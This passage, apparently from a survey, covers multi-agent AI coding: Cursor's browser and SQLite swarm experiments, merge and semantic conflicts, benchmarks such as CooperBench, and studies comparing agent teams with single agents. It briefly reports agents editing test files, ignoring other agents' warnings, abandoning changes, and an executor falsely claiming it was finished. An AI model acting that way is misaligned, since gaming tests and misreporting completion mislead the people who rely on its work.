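On 16 January, two days after Cursor announced the project, the blog post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the public code did not compile. The blogger could not find a single commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor's tolerance for errors meant that anyone who tried to use the code got a version that did not compile. This does not prove that the browser had never compiled, because 100 commits took only six minutes at the peak rate.

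Cursor soon added build instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes following them on 19 January and getting a working browser. Google's home page and his own site were readable and looked mostly right, with faults such as unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign. JavaScript did not work yet because an agent had disabled it while others were still building the engine.

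Software Improvement Group, which sells the analysis tool it used, estimated in *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) that the code would have taken people about 110 years of work. It gave FastRender 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees. A change would take about four times as long as in code with the company's recommended score of 4. The architecture scored 2.1 because the components depended too heavily on each other. The company did not test how accurately the browser displayed pages.

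A developer who posts as polyglotfacto found that the code that decides when to redraw the page incorrectly implements the web standard it cites. He argues that people with expert knowledge should design the architecture and review the agents' work, and that a judge agent cannot replace them.

The blogger embedding-shapes also built a browser, using a single Codex agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the agent produced a good basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. He puts FastRender at about 1.6 million lines, while Software Improvement Group puts it at over 3 million. The two projects are not equivalent, since a skilled engineer guided the single agent throughout and FastRender attempted more. Still, building a browser that displays ordinary pages did not require a thousand agents. Lin wrote, when introducing Cursor's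 later SQLite experiment, that FastRender "fell far short of polished software".

### What a handoff carries

A commit shows a planner which code changed, but not what the worker tried first or is unsure about. Cursor's handoffs therefore include the result along with concerns, unexpected findings and any departures from the task.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what happens without such an explanation. They had a Qwen model start 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks and interrupted it at set points, such as after its first edit or first test result. A second agent then took over. In some runs it received only the original task and the repository as the first agent had left it. In others it also received the first agent's full record, a summary, or notes under fixed headings such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts.

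| What the second agent received | Typical length of first prompt, in characters | Median steps, Qwen | Solved, Qwen | Solved, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository and task only | 7,200 | 99 | 46.4% | 34.3% |
| Also the full record | 87,000 | 41 | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Also a summary | 9,800 | 53 | 51.4% | 43.6% |
| Also structured notes | 10,000 | 55 | 50.8% | 44.8% |

Steps here include both the agent's actions and their results. Notes of about 3,000 characters saved most of the effort that the full record saved. They helped the success rate less, and for two of the three models that took over, the gains could be due to chance. The lack of an explanation caused the most trouble after a failed test, because the files do not show what failed or why the first agent changed them.

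The solved rates are inflated because the code was already correct at 61 of the 181 points where an agent took over. At the 110 points where the code still needed work, agents given only the repository succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, and the best form of handoff raised this to between 24% and 28%. All the models were fairly small, so stronger ones might recover more from the code alone.

Passing on everything can also be wasteful. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested switching from a cheap model to an expensive one partway through a web search task. The expensive model took about 30 steps to finish when it was given the cheap model's raw record and 33 when it started over, but continuing from the record cost more.

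Details can also get lost when a lead agent delegates work to a helper. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a lead that asked a coding agent for a program to review contracts. The contract's text was in a field called `file_data`, but the lead said only that it was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed three other names, so the finished program never read the contract's text. In a single-agent system, the agent writing the code would have read the field's name itself.

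Shared notes let agents avoid repeating such details in every message. In Cursor's later system, agents write and maintain a folder called the "Field Guide", and every new agent receives its index. Lin calls the early results promising. Osmani advises against letting agents write shared instructions without approval, citing ETH Zurich research in which instruction files written by models lowered success rates by about 3% on average and raised costs by over 20%. Files written by developers raised success rates by about 4%. Cursor's notes record surprises from a project the agents built themselves, so they may be more useful than general instructions for somebody else's code.

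### In current products

In Osmani's example of a Claude Code agent team adding a search feature, the agent writing the tests has to wait for the search code. When that code is complete, the software automatically unblocks the testing task on the team's shared list. The agent that wrote the code also messages the agent building the search page directly to say what format the results will have. Cursor's early agents, by contrast, had to manage their shared file themselves, which led to much of the trouble they had. Osmani recommends teams of three to five, based on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

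In the cloud versions of Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Google's Jules, the user does most of the planner's job by assigning separate tasks, and each agent returns a pull request. Jules asks the user to approve a plan before it writes any code. Copilot reviews its own changes before it asks a person to look at them, so it acts as both writer and critic.

Cursor has brought its fleets of agents into its main product. Developers can run fleets in parallel in Cursor 3, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

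## How many agents change the same code

The agents' changes have to end up in one program, however the system divides the work. If all the agents edited the same copy of the files, one could overwrite another's work or run its tests while another agent's edit was half finished. Most systems therefore give each agent its own copy and combine the changes later.

### From separate copies to one program

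Suppose a lead agent assigns two tasks in the shop's program. Worker A has to make price lookups faster, and worker B has to add a function that starts a sale. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The lead first makes sure the program runs, adds placeholder functions if the tasks need them, and commits the result to the main branch so that both workers start from the same version.

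Each worker then gets a worktree, which is a folder with its own branch that shares one store of the project's history with the other worktrees (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). A normal repository folder can have only one branch open at a time, so without worktrees, two agents would have to take turns or work in two full copies of the repository.

A worktree separates only the files. Two agents that start the shop's program may still try to use the same network port, or one may delete test customers from a database that the other is using. Developers can give each worktree its own ports and scratch database. They can also run each agent in a container, which separates running programs as well as files. Two containers may still call the same outside service, however.

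When no lead assigns the tasks, agents that choose from a shared list have to claim each task, or two of them may start the same job. In February 2026, a developer who posts as kiankyars handled this with lock files, small files in the repository that mark tasks as taken. Six agents, two each of Claude, Codex and Gemini, worked on a database modelled on SQLite. Each one downloaded the latest code, claimed a task, wrote and tested its change, and uploaded the result.

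The agents made 154 commits in three days, and 84 of them (54.5%) did nothing but claim tasks, release them or deal with old locks. A commit that claims a task is tiny compared with one that adds a feature, so this share doesn't measure how much effort went into coordination. The finished program passed all 282 of the agents' own tests but only 64 queries from an outside test suite, mostly because it lacked features that the other queries needed. The developer considers duplicated code the largest problem with parallel agents. An agent that was supposed to clean it up ran only once, at the end, and stopped halfway.

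When worker A has finished and tested its change, it commits the change and the lead merges it into the main branch. Merges have to happen one at a time. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that creates a worktree for every task and uses a lock on the repository to keep merges from overlapping. By the time worker B finishes, the main branch contains A's change. If both workers changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict. In the procedure above, the worker whose commit caused the conflict brings the latest main branch into its own worktree, resolves the conflict there and submits its work again.

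The last step is to run the tests on the combined program, because each worker has tested only its own changes. If the test suite is slow, the lead may save time by testing several merges at once, but then a failure does not show which change caused it.

### How often changes collide

Suppose 16 agents each edit one file, chosen at random from 200. The second agent avoids the first one's file with a probability of 199/200, the third avoids the first two with a probability of 198/200, and so on. The chance that all 16 pick different files is:

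(199/200) × (198/200) × … × (185/200) ≈ 0.54

The chance that at least two of 16 agents pick the same file is about 46%, compared with 5% for five agents. The risk grows quickly because any two agents can pick the same file, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with five agents to 120 with 16.

Real edits tend to concentrate in certain files, which makes collisions more likely. Almost any new feature in the shop's program needs a line in the file that lists the program's pages, and many also need a new setting. If half of all edits went to ten files and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining 190, the chance of a collision among 16 agents would rise from 46% to about 94%.

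Two edits to the same file do not always cause a merge conflict, because Git can combine changes to different parts of it. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) measured how often conflicts happen by merging pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open at the same time, one pair per repository. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same coding product, such as Codex, and in 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different products. The second group is small, and projects that use several products may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that mixing products causes more conflicts.

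About 42% of the conflicts involved a whole file. Either one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created a file with the same name. Some of these conflicts may be between alternative attempts at the same task, of which the developer meant to keep only one.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tried to merge 107,026 agent-written pull requests into their target branches, and 27.7% conflicted. The rate rose from about 10% for changes of around two lines to nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines, which is a reason to keep tasks small. The sample excludes all accepted pull requests, so the overall conflict rate for agents' work is probably lower.

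### Changes that merge cleanly but fail together

Git compares text and has no information about what the code is for. Suppose worker A speeds up the shop's program by keeping a copy of every price it has already looked up:

```python
saved = {}

def price(item):
    if item not in saved:
        saved[item] = database[item]
    return saved[item]

def set_price(item, amount):
    database[item] = amount
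    saved.pop(item, None)    # discard the outdated copy
```

Worker B, who has not seen this change, adds a function that starts a sale:

```python
def start_sale(sale_prices):
    database.update(sale_prices)
```

The two changes are in different places, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and each works on its own. In the combined program, a customer looks up a jacket that costs 100, the sale lowers it to 80, and the next customer still sees 100. Worker A's code works correctly only if every price change discards the saved copy, and worker B's function doesn't discard it.

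This is a semantic conflict, in which two changes merge cleanly and work alone but fail together. Some semantic conflicts are easy to detect. If one agent renames a function and another calls it by its old name, the program will fail to build in many programming languages. But the outdated price causes no error message. To catch it, a test would have to look up a price, start a sale and look up the price again, and neither worker had a reason to write that test.

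*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports a case with GPT-6.1 Sol in which one subagent called another's module with an argument that the module did not accept, and 34 tests failed until a third subagent fixed it. Across the study's projects, agents' edits to shared code broke 197 tests, and 108 of them never passed again.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, built a benchmark for semantic conflicts, with a price example much like the one above. Their measure counts only the failures that appear when two changes come together:

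new failures = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

F_A is the set of tests that fail with only change A applied, F_B is the set that fail with only change B, and F_AB is the set that fail with both applied together. The formula counts the tests in F_AB that are in neither F_A nor F_B.

In the first experiment, Xia and colleagues started from 685 merged pull requests to Django, a web framework, and found 417 pairs that changed a common file, merged cleanly and could start from the same version. An AI agent then did the two tasks in each pair separately. Only one of the 834 runs produced a new failure. An earlier, higher count was misleading, partly because agents had sometimes edited the test files. The researchers had also tested each change alone only on its own task's tests, so they missed other damage it caused by itself.

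A second experiment forced the agents to work with outdated information. The researchers took 12 small functions from Django and wrote three breaking changes for each. One renamed the function, another added a required argument and the third changed the type of the result. GPT-5.5, which could not see the change, wrote new code that used the function. For example, one change renamed `phone2numeric`, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5's code called the function by its old name, so the merged program crashed.

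This happened in 105 of 108 runs. When GPT-5.5 received a short, accurate message about the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. In some of the other 19 runs, the agent responded to the message by editing the shared function itself, which caused an ordinary merge conflict.

In everyday work, the rate among agents working in parallel before any review is probably between one in 834 and 105 in 108. The first experiment used tasks from changes that people had already reviewed and made compatible, and the second was designed to produce failures. Xia and colleagues say that measuring the everyday rate would require records of agents working in parallel before review.

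Repairing a semantic conflict requires knowing what the code is supposed to do. In one experiment from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same class. One stored students in a list, while the other used a dictionary, a structure that looks things up by name. A third agent then combined the two versions. Its result passed 30 of 31 tests when it had the full specification, and 2 when it had only a report of where the versions clashed.

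### Agents that can warn each other

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether letting agents talk while they work prevents these failures, using 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features that can coexist but usually need changes to the same code. Two agents worked on one feature each in separate containers and could message each other at any time. The benchmark's software then merged their changes, resolved trivial conflicts and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent did both features.

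| Model | One agent with both features | Two agents with one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, and the features succeeded or failed independently, the rate would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

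Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not raise the final success rate. GPT-5 succeeded on 27.9% of the tasks both with and without messages. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines, which prevents merge conflicts, but failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use.

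Some agents also ignored warnings from other agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warned another, partly in capital letters, that adding the first agent's code to the second agent's branch would cause a conflict. The second agent replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. Its copy contained a mistake, and the merged program failed the tests.

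In the version of the paper presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, compared with three out of ten for agents. This suggests that the agents didn't fail simply because the tasks are hard to split. The best models also failed about half of the tasks on which each agent could build its own feature alone.

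Agents in CooperBench work under harder conditions than in most real systems, though. The tasks overlap by design, neither agent can see the other's code, and no lead settles disagreements or sends failed work back. The models in the table also date from 2025.

Preventing clashes may work better than warning about them. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared three approaches over nine scripted scenarios. Agents without coordination produced 13 merge conflicts, agents that received a warning when their edits clashed produced 12, and agents whose edits a planner had scheduled in advance produced none. The warnings came too late because the agents had already written the clashing code. Nine scenarios are very few, and the project tested its own planner. Scheduling also makes some agents wait, which loses part of the speed that parallel work is supposed to bring.

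### Cursor's SQLite experiment

Cursor tried to solve these problems at a much larger scale after its browser project. In July 2026 it compared its old and new "swarms", or large groups of agents, on a task the old one had struggled with: building SQLite in the Rust programming language from its 835-page manual. Cursor withheld the source code, the test suites, the finished program and internet access.

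Cursor scored the results with sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project that contains millions of database queries with known answers. The agents were not told about it, and Lin says that people checked the code after each run for cheating and shortcuts. Withholding the source code had a limited effect because it has been public for more than twenty years, so the models had very probably seen it in training. This makes the scores less impressive but matters less for comparing the swarms, since both used the same models.

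Cursor tried four setups. One used GPT-5.5 for every role, and another used Grok 4.5 for every role. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 did the planning, and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 wrote the code. After four hours, the new swarm's programs answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11% to 77% for the old swarm's. All four of the new swarm's programs later reached 100%.

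The Grok 4.5 runs differed most in how the agents behaved. In about two hours, the old swarm made 68,000 commits and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and Cursor paused it. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and scored 80%. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file, which collected 7,771 conflicts, compared with 47 for the worst file in the new run.

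Part of this improvement came from making fewer commits. Lin says the old run committed about 70 times as fast as the new one, which means the new run made roughly one commit every seven seconds, or about 1,900 in four hours. It could therefore still have had one conflict for every two commits, compared with about one per commit in the old run. Lin suspects that most of the old swarm's commits were wasted work. Cursor also built its own version-control system, which can peak at around 1,000 commits per second, but the new Grok 4.5 run's average pace was far below that.

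**Duplicate designs.** Planners in the old Grok 4.5 run duplicated each other's work, so the program was split into 54 packages, three of them for the same query language. The new run used nine packages. Planners in the new swarm settle shared design questions before they hand out tasks, and they record their decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to the document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them.

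Workers were bad at resolving their own merge conflicts, usually overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. Cursor now gives each conflict to an agent that wrote neither change, whereas in the procedure described earlier, the worker that caused the conflict resolves it. That worker knows its own change best, but it has to stop and learn about the other one.

Some files grew too large because many agents each added a little to them and no agent was responsible for keeping them small. A worker can now flag a file as too large. The system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up.

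Cursor's agents avoided changing core code even when the design required it. Cursor now lets an agent break other code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. The compiler then reports an error wherever code still relies on the old design, and the agents that run into these errors read the comment and update their own code.

The new swarm also wrote much shorter programs. With Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old swarm's database engine was 64,305 lines long and the new one's was 9,908. Because Cursor made all the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

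Cursor was also testing its own product, on a task it already knew was difficult for the old version, and Lin describes only one run for each combination of swarm and models. The choice of models favoured the new swarm too. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents running that model went into "runaway spirals". Cursor had no time to adjust the instructions, so it used GPT-5.5 instead.

A perfect score on sqllogictest means the database returns the right answers to queries. It does not show whether data survives a power cut, or what happens when several programs write to the same file. SQLite's own developers use four independent sets of tests, with about 590 times as much test code as database code.

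Outsiders can examine only minisqlite, the code Cursor published from a separate run with Opus 4.8 as the sole model. Lin says Cursor had given it just an initial look. The essay *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* counts about 200,000 lines of Rust and 5,650 tests. It found that other programs cannot use minisqlite through SQLite's standard C interface, and that nothing stops two programs from changing the same database file at once. These gaps would rule out many normal uses of SQLite, though the essay may not be fully reliable, since it places the 70,000 conflicts in the browser project.

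### What the runs cost

All four mixes reached the same final score at very different prices. The Decoder gives the totals from Cursor's chart:

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so the price of the worker model strongly affects the total cost. The Composer workers in the cheapest run cost $411 in total, while the GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373. The Opus planner used a small share of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of its run's cost. Lin concludes that a large task needs an expensive model only for a few steps, such as dividing up the work and making design decisions.

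The gap between the workers' costs seems to come from token use as well as prices. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion, so the GPT-5.5 run would have cost far more even at the same price per token. The Decoder, which reported these counts, attributes the gap almost entirely to prices.

The choice of planner can also change how much work the workers do. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it planned so briefly that its share of the bill was slightly smaller. However, its Composer workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's, which made the whole run about $900 more expensive. Fable's shorter plans may have left more for the workers to figure out, but with one run of each, the difference could also be chance.

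## When extra agents help and when they hurt

Several agents finish a job sooner than one only if parts of the work can happen at the same time. Suppose a new feature for the shop's program would take one agent ten hours. Two of those hours go on settling the database design at the start and testing the combined program at the end, and extra agents cannot shorten either step. Sixteen agents could split the other eight hours and finish them in thirty minutes. The whole job would then take two and a half hours, a fourfold gain. The general formula is known as Amdahl's law:

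speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the job that has to happen in sequence and N is the number of agents. With s = 0.2, sixteen agents give a speedup of 1/(0.2 + 0.05) = 4, and no number of agents can give more than 1/0.2 = 5.

Coordination reduces the gain further. If, as an illustration, each agent after the first adds 1% of the original job's time in messages, merging and waiting, nine agents are 2.7 times as fast as one, sixteen are 2.5 times as fast, and thirty-two are only 1.9 times as fast. Beyond a certain point, every new agent slows the job down. The sequential share can also grow during a job, as it did when agents building a compiler all got stuck at the same point in the Linux kernel.

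Amdahl's law describes only speed. Researchers test whether the quality of the work also changes by giving the same tasks to one agent and to several.

### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the instructions and tools the same throughout.

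One study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents each worked alone, and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In teams with a lead, one agent handed out subtasks and checked the results. Debating agents discussed the problem in rounds until they agreed. Hybrid teams had a lead, but the helpers could also message each other. Every system had the same limit on total steps, so each team member got fewer steps than the single agent.

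| Tasks | Single agent's score | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web navigation (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

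The changes are relative to the single agent's score. On PlanCraft, for example, a single agent scored 56.8% and independent agents scored 17.0%, a fall of 70%.

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because it splits into separate questions. One agent looked into news and regulation, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent had to explore the questions one after another and did not get far with any of them.

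PlanCraft is the opposite case. To make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. The team with a lead assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and messages between agents used up steps the team needed for the task.

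Debating agents scored 34.7% on web navigation, about three points more than a single agent. A team with a lead did no better than one agent, and independent agents did much worse.

All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent at fixing bugs, but only the independent agents, at 44.4%, did clearly worse. The best team scored 51.1%, which is about two fewer solved tasks than the single agent out of 160 across eight models. The evidence is weak because Kim and colleagues used only 20 SWE-bench tasks for each combination of model and agent setup.

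The token budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report that a single agent achieved five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a hybrid team, although the two had almost the same success rate. This implies that the hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens. If so, extra tokens may account for some of the gain on financial analysis, but they cannot explain the losses on PlanCraft.

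### The ceiling near 45%

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict performance from the task, the language model and the team. One part of it describes how the effect of adding agents depends on how well a single agent already does:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect of adding agents is zero when P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. More agents should help below that score and hurt above it. One reason is that a high score leaves less room for improvement, while coordination overhead stays the same.

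The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In a separate test, the full model picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice.

Some results are exceptions to the averages in the table. Debating agents did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%. A team with a lead did 19% worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored only 34.4%.

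The position of the threshold is also uncertain. The 0.040 in the formula has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and changing it moves the point where the effect reaches zero. Kim and colleagues also ran a stricter analysis that treats results from the same benchmark as related. The single agent's score still predicted performance, but this mostly means that teams also do well on tasks that one agent does well. The ceiling depends on a different term, which makes extra agents less useful at high scores, and in the stricter analysis that term became only a "directional pattern".

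The study's 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, presents the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The data don't support a much stronger claim. Whether a task passes the threshold also depends on the model, so a task on which a single agent scores 30% today may pass with next year's model.

### How errors spread

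Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold with independent agents, 7.8-fold with debating agents, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a lead. These figures estimate, from records of token use, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often agents fail. Across all six benchmarks, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

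The ranking makes sense given how each team handles mistakes. When agents work independently, any mistake goes straight into the combined answer. A lead agent can notice when one result contradicts another, and debating agents can challenge each other.

To classify the errors, Kim and colleagues built on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. Earlier examples include the lead that never named the contract's field (a faulty specification), the CooperBench agent that ignored a warning (misalignment), and the Cursor executor that wrongly claimed to be finished (a failure to verify).

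Kim and colleagues used four categories of their own and measured how often each occurred:

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Debating | With a lead | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | not given |
| Calculation errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | not given |
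| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

A lead agent reduced omissions more than other errors, probably because it sees every agent's result and can notice what is missing. Hybrid teams had by far the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. They also sent messages along more routes than any other type of team, which created more chances for these failures.

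### How many agents

Communication grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response, roughly follows:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent averaged 7.2 turns. The predicted number rises to about 24 with three agents, about 69 with six, and 157 with ten. Under a fixed budget, each agent in a large team therefore has little left for its own work, and Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents. That limit depends on the model and the budget, though. In their test with up to nine agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

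Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) used up to 32 agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book, in which he argued that adding people to a software project can slow it down. The agents worked on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, in fixed roles like architect and engineer. As the number of agents grew, the number of tokens per agent fell at first, was lowest at around eight agents in most applications, and then rose.

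In the study, total token use rose with every increase in team size. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens on a job and eight agents use 400,000 between them, each of the eight uses half as many tokens as the single agent, but the job takes four times as many. This part of the study also did not measure whether larger teams built better applications, so it does not show that eight is the best team size.

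Wu and colleagues measured quality in a second experiment, which tested their own multi-agent system on five web applications. In this system, a coordinator directs specialists and restricts direct messages between them. It completed 84% of the required functions on average, compared with 51% for MetaGPT. The gap was much smaller against Claude Code, which represented a single agent: 85.7% compared with 82.0%. The team also took longer, averaging 214.5 seconds to Claude Code's 159.7. The well-organised team was therefore clearly better than the badly organised one, but only slightly better than one good agent.

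Five small applications are not enough to settle the question, and some of the numbers look wrong. The study lists 1,174 tokens for one program of more than 1,000 lines, which would be about one token per line. The average token counts include this figure, so they are weak evidence of which system costs less.

### Code review

Code review seems well suited to a team of agents, because a reviewer has to consider security, speed, readability and much else. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) tested this on 328 changes to Java programs, using GPT-4o mini in every system.

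Li and colleagues ran two comparisons. The first was between Hydra Reviewer, an existing system with 18 agents that each look for one kind of problem, and a single agent that received all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. For the second, they built agents that could use tools, such as a program that predicts defects. They compared one agent that had all the tools with a team in which each agent had a single specialist tool and could hand control to another member.

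| Reviewer | Fully accurate comments | Comments that ask for a real improvement | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer, 18 agents | 48.6% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent with the same instructions | 55.8% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Team with one specialist tool each | 74.9% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with all the tools | 63.6% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

The single agents did better on most measures while using a small fraction of the tokens. In the first comparison, another system then rewrote the code to follow the review comments. The versions based on Hydra Reviewer's comments had significantly more problems than those based on the single-agent comments in 15 of 18 categories.

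The comments from the team with tools were fully accurate about 11 percentage points more often than the single agent's, one clear advantage that Li and colleagues play down. If partly accurate comments count too, the single agent leads by 89.3% to 85.9%.

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and language models judged the comments. Splitting the tools may also have handicapped the team, since no member could combine two specialist tools. The study is a good reason not to create a separate agent for every kind of problem, but it does not test reviewers that run on different models.

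### Software design

Kanamarlapudi and K (2026) tested a second model as reviewer in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*. They compared 12 set-ups for producing a written design for software such as a billing system or a collaborative editor. The set-ups varied in whether one agent was in charge, whether agents had special roles, and whether they cooperated or argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, and three other models scored them from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria.

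| Set-up | Score out of 5 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh reviewer that demands complete rewrites | 4.637 | $0.43 |
| Reviewer from a different model family | 4.606 | $0.27 |
| Three specialist reviewers | 4.552 | $0.18 |
| One agent, one draft | 4.514 | $0.08 |
| One agent that revises its own draft | 4.503 | $0.33 |
| Reviewer using the same model | 4.493 | $0.42 |
| Three separate designs, merged simply | 3.752 | $0.34 |

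The three separate designs did badly because of the merging step. The merging agent received about 25,000 tokens and wrote only about 5,000, so it dropped whole sections, including error handling in one case. Giving the merging agent the scoring criteria raised the score to 4.326, still below that of a single draft.

The differences among the other set-ups are small. The best one scored 0.12 points more than a single draft and cost about five times as much. Kanamarlapudi and K write that all three judges put the harsh reviewer first, but their table shows that two of them scored the reviewer from a different model family higher. They also report 520 runs, although 12 set-ups, eight tasks and five repetitions make 480. Nobody built any of the designs, so the scores reflect what language models rate highly in a document.

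### Cognition against Anthropic

In 2025 two makers of agents disagreed about whether to use teams of agents. Cognition, the company behind Devin, advised against it. It argued that every action an agent takes contains unstated decisions, and that agents that can't see each other's full history will make conflicting ones, a problem that a single agent with one continuous history avoids.

In the same year, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends out subagents to search for information in parallel. Anthropic reported that the system got better results than a single agent but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that Anthropic itself attributed much of the advantage to the extra computing.

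The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the companies had different work in mind. Agents that write parts of the same program can break each other's code, as the semantic conflicts in the previous section show, but subagents that read different web pages don't have this problem. The results of Kim and colleagues follow the same pattern, with large gains from extra agents on financial research and none on bug fixes.

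Anthropic has since published evidence for part of Cognition's case. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle as long-term colleagues with no fixed hierarchy.

Anthropic tested this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work.

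Giving the agents set roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference. Every version of the game was bad, with a baffling interface and a pace too fast or too slow for a human player. Newer models were better at merging code but still did not produce a game worth playing.

### Where the gains come from

A team may do better than a single agent because its members work in parallel, have separate context windows, or check each other's work, or simply because the team uses more tokens. Most comparisons change several of these factors at once.

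To control for token use, Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens and asked them questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for debating agents and 37.6% for agents working in sequence. Teams did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent came first or was statistically level with the best team.

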